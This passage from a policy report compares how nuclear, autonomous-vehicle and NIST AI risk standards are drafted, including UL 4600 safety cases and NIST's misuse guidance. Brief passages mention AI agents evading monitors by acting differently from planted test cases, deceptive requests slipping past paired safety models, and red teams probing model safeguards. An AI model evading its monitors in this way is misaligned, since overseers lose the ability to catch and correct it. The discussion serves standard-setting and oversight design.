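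Other gaps will have to wait for more research. In its long-term plan for the standards, the IAEA (2025) says that a new topic needs "a certain level of maturity" before work starts on a Safety Guide. Where knowledge or experience is insufficient, the agency should consider a less formal publication, such as a Safety Report. This keeps a tentative suggestion from looking like an established recommendation, but it can leave regulators without agreed guidance when a company applies to build a new reactor. Some regulators therefore write their own rules first. In 2026, Nuclear Engineering International reported that the US regulator had issued a final rule for licensing different reactor technologies, about five years before the IAEA plans to finish its new design standard.

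### What AI drafters can borrow

An AI standards body could adopt much of this procedure. It could publish a comment table with reasons, put immature topics in a separate kind of document, and copy the gap review. Suppose a standard is written for models that answer one user's questions, and developers then release agents that work for days and give each other instructions. Reviewers could check each provision and record whether it still makes sense. The problem of factory-built reactors would come up here too, because AI developers often train a model before they know who will deploy it or for what.

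The content of nuclear standards is harder to copy because it depends on decades of operating experience with a few similar designs. Novel reactors lack that experience too. In *Projecting Regulatory Expectations for Advanced Reactor Designs*, Viktorov (2011) of the Canadian regulator argues that research, modelling and prototypes can help them to satisfy the principle that designers should use "proven technology". AI developers also run tests and limited trials before a wide release. But a prototype reactor obeys the same known physics as the full-size plant, whereas a model may behave quite differently in ordinary use from how it behaved in a test.

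Nuclear standards also rely on state regulators with the staff to examine a design for years and the power to refuse a licence. When a requirement includes the phrase "as far as practicable", a regulator decides what is practicable. Most governments do not license AI models before release, so the developer often makes that judgement about its own product. An AI standard that used the phrase would need to specify who decides what is practicable.

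Defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection, is harder to assess in AI than in nuclear plants because AI lacks a comparable, measurable physics of failure. Nuclear engineers can put two pumps in separate buildings with separate power supplies and estimate how likely both are to fail together. An AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use a second model to monitor its answers. But if both models learned from similar data, the same deceptive request might get past both, and there is no settled way to calculate how often that would happen. A standard could already recommend several layers of protection, but would have to list a method for measuring their independence as a direction for further development.

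## Self-driving vehicles: UL 4600

Self-driving vehicles also depend on software whose failures engineers cannot calculate in advance. Developers train much of it on examples and can't be sure how it will respond to a scene unlike those examples. UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. When the first edition came out in 2020, the industry had not settled on how to design or test such vehicles. UL 4600 therefore leaves both choices to developers and sets rules for how they must argue that their vehicles are safe.

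### From a talk in 2018 to three editions

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A month later, Mike Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, spoke about self-driving vehicles at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards developer. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Deborah Prince, who managed standards there, then began discussing a new standard with Wagner.

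Philip Koopman, Wagner's colleague and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor. Staff of the two organisations wrote an initial draft in 2019. Underwriters Laboratories' *Intent and key principles* records that a review draft followed in October. A panel voted on a version dated 13 December. According to the catalogue entry for Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), that version differs only slightly from the first edition, which ran to 281 pages and appeared on 1 April 2020. The project took just under two years.

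The panel had 31 voting members. Some came from car makers and self-driving developers, including Nissan, Uber, Argo AI and Aurora. Others came from the insurer Liberty Mutual, universities, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) lists Germany, Britain, Sweden, China and Singapore among the members' home countries. This mix fits ANSI's rules on balance. Outsiders could propose text and comment on it online but could not vote.

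The panel received hundreds of comments before it approved the text. UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit's standards arm, now handles all proposals, comments and votes through one website under its *ULSE ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025). A proposer can first test support in an optional 14-day review, according to the organization's *Understanding the Standards Development Process*. Committee members then vote and comment, and other stakeholders can also comment. Anyone can appeal in writing on safety or procedural issues.

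Edge Case Research sold tools and services for testing autonomous vehicles, as The Robot Report noted, so it stood to gain if the standard created demand for them. The panel's vote was the main check on this interest. The standard also doesn't require developers to buy an assessment from Edge Case Research or any other outside company.

Underwriters Laboratories expected to update UL 4600 about once a year. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* dates the second edition to 15 March 2022 and lists revised requirements on safety cases, sensors, object tracking, and passengers getting in and out. A separate panel had started writing a standard for trucks, but its members decided that trucks and cars were too similar to need two documents. The third edition therefore added trucks, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of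 UL 4600* (2023) announced the change in March 2023. In June 2026, ANSI's web store still listed this edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. Anyone can propose a change at any time, but that has not been enough to produce a new edition every year.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting UL 4600 for Edge Case Research, explained that a safety case's claims define what "safe" means, its arguments give the reasons for believing that the vehicle meets that definition, and its evidence supplies the data.

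UL 4600 requires a safety case and prescribes the topics it must cover. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech. "We're standardizing the safety case." The standard doesn't require any particular sensor, set a pass mark for tests or fix an acceptable level of risk. A developer can leave out lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, if it can explain why the car is safe without it.

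UL 4600 requires a developer to justify whatever test it uses for a learned driving system, and a developer that cannot do so fails to conform. The developer, rather than the committee, therefore supplies the justification that Mittelstadt asked for. Because the subject is immature, the committee could instead have left it to a less formal document, as ISO and the IAEA often do, or listed "better tests for learned driving systems" as a direction for development.

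Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* argues that it was not too early for a standard, because rules for judging an explanation do not lock in any technology. This is persuasive for the design of the vehicle, but such rules leave the developer to decide how safe the vehicle has to be. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, so whoever writes the case also has to define safety. Two companies could therefore conform while aiming for very different crash rates.

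### How the graded prompts work

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are topics that the safety case may have to cover. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. The developer decides how to address each topic.

UL 4600 grades its prompts as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Broadly, a developer has to address every mandatory prompt. It can set aside a required prompt only if the topic does not fit the vehicle, and it has to explain why in the safety case. For example, a prompt about passengers forgetting their seat belts does not fit a delivery vehicle without seats. A developer has more freedom to omit a highly recommended prompt but should still give a reason, while recommended prompts are optional. A further label, "pitfall", marks a known mistake.

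*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) gives examples of two of the grades. A required prompt covers conditions that are difficult to reproduce in a test, and calls for measurements that show whether the evidence still holds. A highly recommended prompt concerns metrics for the company's safety culture. Drafters could reasonably grade this one lower, because engineers know much less about measuring a culture than about measuring a sensor.

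Another highly recommended prompt is to add up all the vehicle's risks and judge the total. Suppose a car has a thousand separate hazards, each causing one death per billion kilometres. Each looks negligible, but together they cause one death per million kilometres, a far higher rate than that of human drivers.

Some readers assumed from the document's length that they had to do everything in it. Koopman replied that developers only have to address what matters for their vehicle, and that the lists are meant to keep them from overlooking something. The lists are not exhaustive, so a developer that has gone through all of them may still have missed a hazard specific to its own design.

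### A pedestrian in reflective clothing

Reflective clothing is a hazard that a developer might overlook. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* that clothes that make people stand out to human drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems. The study covered systems that assist a human driver, but a driverless car could have the same weakness.

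Suppose a company plans a driverless taxi service in a city. The main claim in its safety case is that the taxis are acceptably safe on that city's streets, and one supporting claim is that they detect pedestrians well enough. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the voting draft of UL 4600 requires the developer to support a claim about perception with at least the false negative rate, which is how often the system misses a real object, and the false positive rate, which is how often it detects an object that isn't there.

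In testing, the taxi misses 20 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 0.2%. But 100 of those pedestrians are road workers wearing reflective strips, and the taxi misses ten of them, or 10%. A developer that looks only at the average will not notice this. A developer that treats unusual clothing as a separate hazard will see the problem and can then retrain the system, add another type of sensor or keep the taxis away from roadworks. If it makes the system more sensitive, it also has to check for false positives, because a car that brakes for pedestrians who aren't there may be hit from behind.

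UL 4600 has no counterpart to the nuclear temperature limit, so the developer still has to propose a miss rate and argue that it is low enough. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* describes how difficult it is to derive specific requirements for the training data and the model's accuracy from a safety requirement for the whole vehicle, and notes that few publications justify the link.

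### The contrast with ISO 26262

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the standard deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers can recognise a malfunction only if they have specified what the system should do. They can specify this for an airbag, which should inflate in a serious crash and at no other time.

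Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train the software on examples instead. A taxi that fails to detect a road worker may have no broken part and no programming error. An engineer could apply ISO 26262 correctly to every component and still not find the problem. Older safety practice also relied on a human driver to respond to failures, and a driverless taxi has no driver.

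Like UL 4600, ISO 26262 requires a safety case, as *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) notes, but UL 4600 also specifies what the case must contain. A developer can use ISO 26262 to argue that its brakes and computers are reliable, then include that argument in a UL 4600 safety case for the whole vehicle. Koopman expected most teams to combine the standards this way, although UL 4600 does not require it.

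### Adoption by companies and regulators

UL Standards & Engagement reports that Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks in the US and Canada, bases its safety case on UL 4600. Waymo and Aurora refer to the standard in their safety case documents. UL Standards & Engagement acknowledges that companies may use it as guidance without seeking certification. There is no special certificate, and companies that conform need not announce it, so outsiders cannot count them.

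It is also hard to tell whether the standard has made vehicles safer. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. This is good evidence about Waymo's cars, but the company uses many methods, so we can't tell from the comparison how much UL 4600 contributed.

US regulators have not made the standard compulsory, although Department of Transportation officials sat on the panel. UL Standards & Engagement states that there are no mandatory federal rules specifically for autonomous vehicles. The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would require makers of autonomous commercial trucks to produce a safety case showing that the trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones. UL 4600 sets no such minimum level of safety. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026) reported that the government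 was also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

On 24 June 2026, governments at the United Nations went further and adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) lists audited safety governance, rigorous testing, continuous monitoring and data recording among the manufacturers' duties. A company with a thorough UL 4600 safety case would already have much of the material these duties require.

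### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A company can write a long safety case that changes nothing about its product. Engineers call this "paper safety". The risk is greatest when staff write the case after the design is complete, because they look for reasons to approve the design. UL 4600's two main safeguards against this are an independent assessment and measurements from vehicles in use.

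The development team first assesses the technical substance of its own safety case. An independent assessor then audits the case, mainly to check that it is complete and that each claim can be traced to evidence. The assessor must be independent of the team but can work for the same company. The approach behind the initial draft had included external assessment. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The second edition revised the text on the difference between external and independent assessors.

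This safeguard is limited. An auditor who checks completeness would notice if the taxi company had no evidence about pedestrians, but might not notice that the tests included too few road workers. The company doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company, and the assessment report states how far the company conforms without revealing what the case contains. Outside experts therefore have little chance of finding mistakes that the company's staff missed.

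Safety performance indicators are harder to satisfy with paperwork. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and the developer attaches it to a particular claim in the safety case. The taxi company might claim that the camera and the lidar rarely disagree about whether a pedestrian is present, and set the threshold at one disagreement per thousand encounters. If the taxis exceed that rate, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. The company then has to find the cause and fix the vehicle, the safety case or both.

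UL 4600 requires developers to use indicators that give early warning of a problem, as well as lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, which reveal it only after the harm. But developers have considerable freedom in choosing thresholds, and a company could set one so high that its vehicles never reach it. An assessor would have to question the threshold to prevent this.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

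Since 2024, AI developers and researchers have tried to write safety cases for frontier models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a research programme on them. Its researchers have published sketches of such cases, including an argument that a model is not capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises much of this work for borrowing the name of the method without enough of its substance. According to the paper, AI researchers usually start from a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they rely on careful decisions throughout the design as well. An equivalent case for an AI model would begin before training, with decisions such as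 leaving certain material on weapons out of the training data, and continue until the developer withdrew the model.

They also find gaps in the reasoning of individual sketches. One sketch cites test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. It doesn't explain why a system that fails those tests would also fail at a real attack, which is often the most doubtful step for frontier models.

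Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the more basic objection that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to badly done safety cases. This answers the objection in principle, but a company that wants to release a model by a certain date has a strong incentive to do the safety case badly, and a standard would need some way to detect this.

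They also reject a proposal to turn successful safety-case arguments into fixed rules, because each argument should suit its own system. UL 4600 offers a compromise by fixing the topics and leaving the arguments open. A similar standard for frontier AI could include a mandatory prompt on how the developer uses a model internally before release, and a highly recommended one on whether staff can raise concerns without harming their careers. Drafters could write such prompts now, before anyone knows the best answers.

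Supporting the answers would be harder. A car developer can cite ISO 26262 for its electronics and a separate UL standard for its lidar, but a frontier AI developer has few comparable standards to cite when it claims that its tests would reveal a dangerous capability, since STREAM covers only how such tests are reported. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, listed UL 4600 among existing safety standards and treated how to certify AI systems as an open research question.

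A taxi company can also limit its claims to certain streets, speeds and weather. A general-purpose model's developer cannot list everything users will ask the model to do, so it is harder to define the environment that the safety case covers. Indicators would also be less reliable. A developer might plant examples of rule-breaking among its AI agents' actions and measure how many a monitoring system misses. But an agent trying to evade the monitor could behave differently from the planted examples, whereas pedestrians do not choose their clothes to avoid being detected by a car.

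## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its successor draft

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a research agency in the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 to improve the country's weights and measures, and it still supplies laboratories with reference materials and runs an official time service. It also writes voluntary guidance for companies, including a framework for cybersecurity. It does not regulate AI developers.

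NIST's main text on AI, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems. UL 4600 covers one kind of product, but NIST's framework has to suit both spam filters and frontier models, and it contains no requirements.

### Eighteen months of drafting

Congress ordered the framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. That July, before writing any of it, NIST issued a request for information that asked the public what the framework should cover. NIST then held a workshop in October and published a short concept paper in December.

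In the concept paper, NIST mentioned "catastrophic risks to society" and said it wanted guidance that was both actionable and broadly adoptable. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes the passage. The two aims are in tension, because an action specific enough to check will usually suit fewer organisations.

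NIST published the first full draft in March 2022 and took comments by email until 29 April. According to the law firm Covington, NIST wanted to know whether the draft was specific enough for different uses, flexible enough to last as the technology changed, and in line with the work of IEEE and ISO/IEC. NIST published a second draft in August and took comments until late September. It also held workshops in March and October. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, 18 months after the request for information.

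NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts, from more than 240 organisations. The biggest change during drafting was to the list of qualities that make a system trustworthy. The March draft sorted them into three classes. Technical characteristics, such as accuracy, were under the designers' direct control, and engineers could generally measure them with statistics. Socio-technical characteristics, which included safety, needed human judgement. Guiding principles, such as fairness, were broad social norms. Version 1.0 has a single list of seven characteristics, each with its own entry on evaluation. Under the earlier scheme, a company could more easily have tested its system for accuracy while only stating a commitment to fairness.

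NIST also weakened the March draft's claim that "AI trustworthiness and risk are inversely related." In version 1.0, it wrote only that measures that improve trustworthiness "can reduce" risk. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since an accurate, well-documented model that protects its users' privacy could still help one of them build a weapon.

Two parts of the framework did not turn out as planned. NIST had announced a separate "Practice Guide" with examples and asked commenters what it should include; this became the online Playbook. NIST had also asked for profiles, which describe how to manage AI risk in a specific setting, and hoped to include some in the next draft. Version 1.0 explains what a profile is but does not contain one.

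It is hard to tell which comments led to these changes because NIST, unlike the IAEA, did not publish a decision on each one. It did post the comments on its website, so anyone can compare them with the later text. On its page about the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST describes the process as "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative". "Consensus" has a looser meaning here than in ISO, because NIST's commenters had no vote and the agency decided when the text was finished.

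### From characteristics to suggested actions

The framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI serve as its principles. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST accepts that these can conflict. For example, removing personal details from the training data may make a model less accurate. Each organisation using the framework has to find the balance that suits its situation.

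NIST divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, roles and responsibilities, and supports the other functions.
- **Map** is for identifying the setting in which people will use the system, and the risks there.
- **Measure** is for testing the system and tracking those risks.
- **Manage** is for deciding which risks to reduce, avoid or accept, and acting on the decision.

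The functions are divided into 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, something that should be true of an organisation that manages AI risk well. The Playbook suggests actions for achieving each outcome. Because it is a separate document, NIST can update it without revising the framework.

NIST wrote the outcomes in the present tense rather than with the usual "shall" or "should", and often didn't name who is responsible. MEASURE 2.6, the subcategory on safety, begins "The AI system is evaluated regularly for safety risks". This wording doesn't specify whether the developer, the company that deploys the system or someone independent of both should do the evaluation.

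The table follows the word "safe" from the list of characteristics down to the Playbook.

| Level | What NIST wrote about safety | What the organisation still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | Under defined conditions, the system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Which conditions to define |
| Category MEASURE 2 | Organisations evaluate systems for the trustworthy characteristics | How much weight to give each characteristic |
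| Subcategory MEASURE 2.6 | Someone has shown that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely | How much risk to tolerate |
| Playbook actions | Stress-test the system beyond its known limits; collect statistics such as injuries and response times; compare the results with the risk tolerance | How many tests to run, and which results are good enough |

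An auditor could check some of this, for instance by asking to see the stress tests and injury records. But the Playbook contains no pass mark, and its last step refers the reader back to a risk tolerance that the organisation set for itself. Two hospitals could therefore both follow MEASURE 2.6 and reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose a system for spotting urgent chest scans misses four urgent scans in every thousand during testing. It would pass at a hospital that has decided to tolerate ten misses per thousand and fail at a hospital that tolerates only one.

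NIST deliberately does not prescribe a risk tolerance in the framework, because tolerance depends on the setting and on the laws and norms that apply there. A single number for both spam filters and chest scans would make no sense. NIST also acknowledges in version 1.0 that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not worked out how to set a tolerance. Working that out is a direction for further development, but NIST raises the problem in its introductory discussion of risk rather than beside MEASURE 2.6, where a user would need it. The problem matters most for frontier AI, because a developer that cannot say how much extra risk of a biological attack is acceptable has nothing to compare its test results with.

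Profiles can narrow the gap. In July 2024 NIST published one on generative AI, which covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. Under MEASURE 2.6, it suggests verifying that a system properly handles queries that could lead to malicious or illegal use, including the creation of weapons, and regularly evaluating whether people can get around the system's safety measures. These actions are much closer to a test than anything in the framework itself. But NIST did not define "properly", so a developer whose model refuses 90% of such queries and one whose model refuses 99.9% could both report that they had followed the profile. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure.

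The framework is voluntary, but companies have some reasons to use it. Barrett and colleagues expected that insurers and courts might treat reasonable use of it as part of due care, as they already do with NIST's cybersecurity framework. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some companies that discover their own violations a defence if they substantially comply with the generative AI profile or a comparable framework. Because the profile contains only suggestions, a judge hearing such a defence would have to decide what counts as complying with it.

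### The Berkeley group's guidance on catastrophic risks

Barrett and colleagues tried to influence the framework by drafting guidance that NIST could copy into it. They assumed that the agency might lack the resources to write in detail about catastrophic risks. Their guidance for version 1.0 covered how to identify unintended uses and misuses of a system, include catastrophic risks in risk and impact assessments, identify and reduce harm to human rights, and report risk factors and incidents.

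They borrowed heavily from NIST's publications. Their scale for rating the size of an impact closely follows a table in the agency's guide to risk assessment. They widened the top of the scale from the nation to "nation or society as a whole" and added a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences. A company that already used NIST's table could therefore rate a catastrophe without learning a new method, and NIST's staff would have had little unfamiliar text to defend.

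The group also wrote criteria for what belonged in version 1.0. The guidance had to be clear and affordable for users, draw on practices and sources that the drafters could cite, fit with existing standards, and stay usable for about ten years. An auditor or an automated test had to be able to check it. If nobody could yet estimate the probability of a harm, it was enough for the user to document a specific process for looking for that harm.

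Whatever failed the test went on a list for later versions or supplementary documents. The group's criteria are unusually explicit about what separates recommended practices from directions for development. The list included a profile for cutting-edge AI with increasingly general purposes, ways to measure how well a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, and ways to assess a system's potential for recursive improvement. Toby Ord suggested this last subject to Guidelight four years later.

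The group had only partial success. After version 1.0 came out, it revised its paper and wrote that the framework "helpfully prompts consideration of systemic and societal-scale risks" but treats catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. The revised paper begins with a note to readers sent there by another document for help with MAP 1.1 (a system's uses) or MAP 5.1 (the likelihood and size of its impacts). The group evidently expected NIST's users to consult its work as a reference separate from the framework.

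Version 1.0 does include one strong recommendation on the subject, that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can sufficiently manage them. The Berkeley group cannot take sole credit for this, since NIST had raised catastrophic risks in the concept paper and heard from many others. The recommendation is also hard to apply, because NIST did not explain how a developer would recognise such a risk.

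NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI resembles the one the group had asked for, but by then an executive order by President Biden had told NIST to write a similar document. The group published its own profile for general-purpose AI in November 2023, before NIST's appeared, and updated it in January 2025. The group's profile keeps the functions and subcategory numbers of NIST's framework, so a company can read the two texts side by side. Under MAP 1.5, where NIST wrote only that organisations determine and document their risk tolerances, the group advises developers to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. It had more freedom than NIST to write this because its text did not have to suit every kind of organisation.

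### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". A week earlier, in a speech at the United Nations, he had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House released a *Fact Sheet* (2026) with the order. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House argued the old name implied that these tools only copy human thinking. Trump had also held a poll on his social media account, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The order cites no other consultation.

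The new term covers the same systems as the old one. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. A spam filter is therefore SI. But the phrase was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, so someone who comes across an SI risk framework could easily assume that it covers only such systems.

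Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects that companies will meanwhile have to manage two vocabularies, one for federal guidance and another for statutes, contracts and their own policies. Wiley warns that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards and state laws. Texas law, for example, refers to NIST's profile by a title that begins with "Artificial Intelligence".

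NIST adapted quickly to the order. By 30 September it had retitled its main page on the subject *Super intelligence*, although the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning systems and ways to limit the damage, though the order had not changed the attacks or the systems themselves.

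The Biden administration announced NIST's centre for testing advanced models in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST still used that name in early 2025, when it invited comments on a draft about the misuse of models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" and signalling a change of priorities. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation.

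The latest change seems to be only in vocabulary. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It uses this name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint guide from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and in NIST's November draft on evaluations, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The NSA's AI centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its name too, which suggests that the executive order is the reason.

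### The draft of version 2.0

NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment on 9 December 2026 and described it as the successor to version 1.0. When NIST published version 1.0, it expected to complete a formal review with outside input by 2028, so the draft is ahead of schedule.

The title uses the new term, but the four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, remain. NIST's announcement shows them in a circular diagram. Keeping them helps organisations that have arranged their policies, records and training around them.

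The push to revise the framework came partly from the White House. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, as NIST notes on its website. The White House presented this as a way to protect free speech and keep ideological bias out of AI.

The clearest target in version 1.0 is GOVERN 3, a category on prioritizing diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risk. One of its subcategories concerns decisions by teams with varied disciplines, experience and backgrounds. A drafter could defend much of this on safety grounds alone, since a team of software engineers may miss a hazard that a nurse would notice. The closest match for climate change is MEASURE 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and running models.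 Misinformation is more prominent in the 2024 profile, under the heading "information integrity".

No single government could order such deletions from an ISO standard, because other countries' national bodies would have to agree. NIST is part of the executive branch and takes instructions from it. Government direction has helped the framework as well as harmed it. The framework exists because Congress ordered it in 2021, and Biden's order led to the generative AI profile. But a change of government can alter the text without any new evidence about risk. A company that builds its procedures around a particular subcategory can't be sure the next edition will keep it.

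Members of the public can send NIST comments on the draft. NIST allowed about six weeks for comments on the first draft in 2022 and on the November 2026 report on attacks. ISO and the IAEA allow more time. Six weeks is tight for a small charity that has to read a long document, consult experts and draft alternative wording.

The Berkeley group's experience suggests that commenters do better to supply finished text than to object in general terms. For MEASURE 2.6, someone could propose that an organisation record who set its risk tolerance, on what evidence, and which test result would stop a release. The organisation would still choose the number itself, as NIST prefers, and an auditor would have specific records to check. NIST could accept such a proposal on its merits, whereas keeping GOVERN 3 would require it to disregard an instruction from the White House.

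## NIST's practice guides for evaluating and managing advanced models

NIST's centre for testing advanced models writes guides mainly for the companies that develop the most capable models and the people who test them, a much narrower audience than that of the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST can therefore recommend more specific actions, but often on subjects where researchers have not settled the basic methods. By early December 2026, it had released drafts of AI 800-1 on misuse, AI 800-2 on benchmark tests, and SP 2400-801 on how much a model improves people's performance, but had not finished any of them.

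### AI 800-1 and its four layers

AI 800-1 covers the deliberate misuse of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could also help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for such guidance within nine months. NIST published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the draft had seven objectives and 21 practices.

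NIST wrote each objective in four layers. The first is the objective itself, an outcome such as measuring the risk of misuse. The second is practices that can help achieve it, the third is recommendations for carrying out each practice well, and the fourth is documentation that could show an outsider what the company did. Practice 4.2, for example, is to have a red team, a group that acts as attackers, try to get past the model's safeguards. One recommendation is to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker. The documentation includes the team's goal, its members' expertise and its results.

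A developer can use a different practice if it documents the alternative in similar detail and explains why it works at least as well. The IAEA's Safety Guides allow substitutes on similar terms, but there a regulator decides whether the substitute is good enough.

When NIST wrote these practices, nobody could measure misuse risk accurately. NIST listed seven reasons for this before the objectives. For example, testers cannot safely try to make a dangerous substance, and there were few good ways to tell whether a safeguard would hold up in real use.

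Some of the recommendations avoid the problem by using tests in which only one result is informative. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could attack a well-defended company network. It can first test the model on a simpler network with no defenders. If the model fails, it would probably fail at the real attack too. If it succeeds, the developer has learned little about the real attack, and NIST advises a more expensive and precise test. This works only if the substitute task really is easier, a step that Feakins and colleagues found missing from some safety cases. As models improve, they also pass more of the easy tests, so developers increasingly need the expensive ones, whose methods are less settled.

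### What changed between the drafts

NIST took comments on the first draft for about six weeks, until 9 September 2024. It published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society.

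In its published comment, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association with nearly 400 members, mainly asked NIST to distinguish practices from directions for development (SIIA, 2024). Where no technical guidance exists for a practice, it wanted NIST to call the practice "aspirational" and indicate what guidance to expect. The table compares this request and the association's other main points with both drafts.

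| The association's point | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Label practices that lack technical guidance as "aspirational" | Defines every objective as an "aspirational outcome"; no labels on practices | Defines every objective as a "target outcome"; a footnote warns that the science may not allow some objectives to be fully achieved; still no labels |
| Consider only the risk that a model adds to what already exists | A recommendation to compare the model with other resources available to an attacker | A statement that the whole guide applies to this "marginal risk", as well as the recommendation |
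| Cover the whole supply chain | Mostly about developers, with a short passage on others | A new section with advice for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Objective 5, on deployment, is extremely hard to meet, especially for open models | Deploy only if the risk is adequately managed; otherwise decide whether to modify, delay or cancel | If the risk cannot be adequately managed, decide whether to modify or delay |
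| Practice 7.1, on public reports, could help attackers and expose companies to lawsuits | Publish as much about tests and safeguards as is safe | The same, with the results of tests after deployment added |

SIIA wanted NIST to label individual practices as "aspirational", but NIST removed the word from the general definition and did not attach it to any practice. The footnote contains a similar warning that covers the whole document, so readers still can't tell which practices are well established. SIIA had a good reason to want individual labels, because lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes such as Colorado's AI law, and they could have used the labels to see which practices were not ready to become compulsory.

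The change to Objective 5 weakened the guide. It no longer lists cancelling a release as an option, and it now advises developers to choose an appropriate "deployment strategy" instead of telling them to deploy only when the risk is adequately managed. The first draft had called only for the risk to be within the developer's own tolerance, though SIIA had feared that people would expect developers to reduce the possibility of harm to zero.

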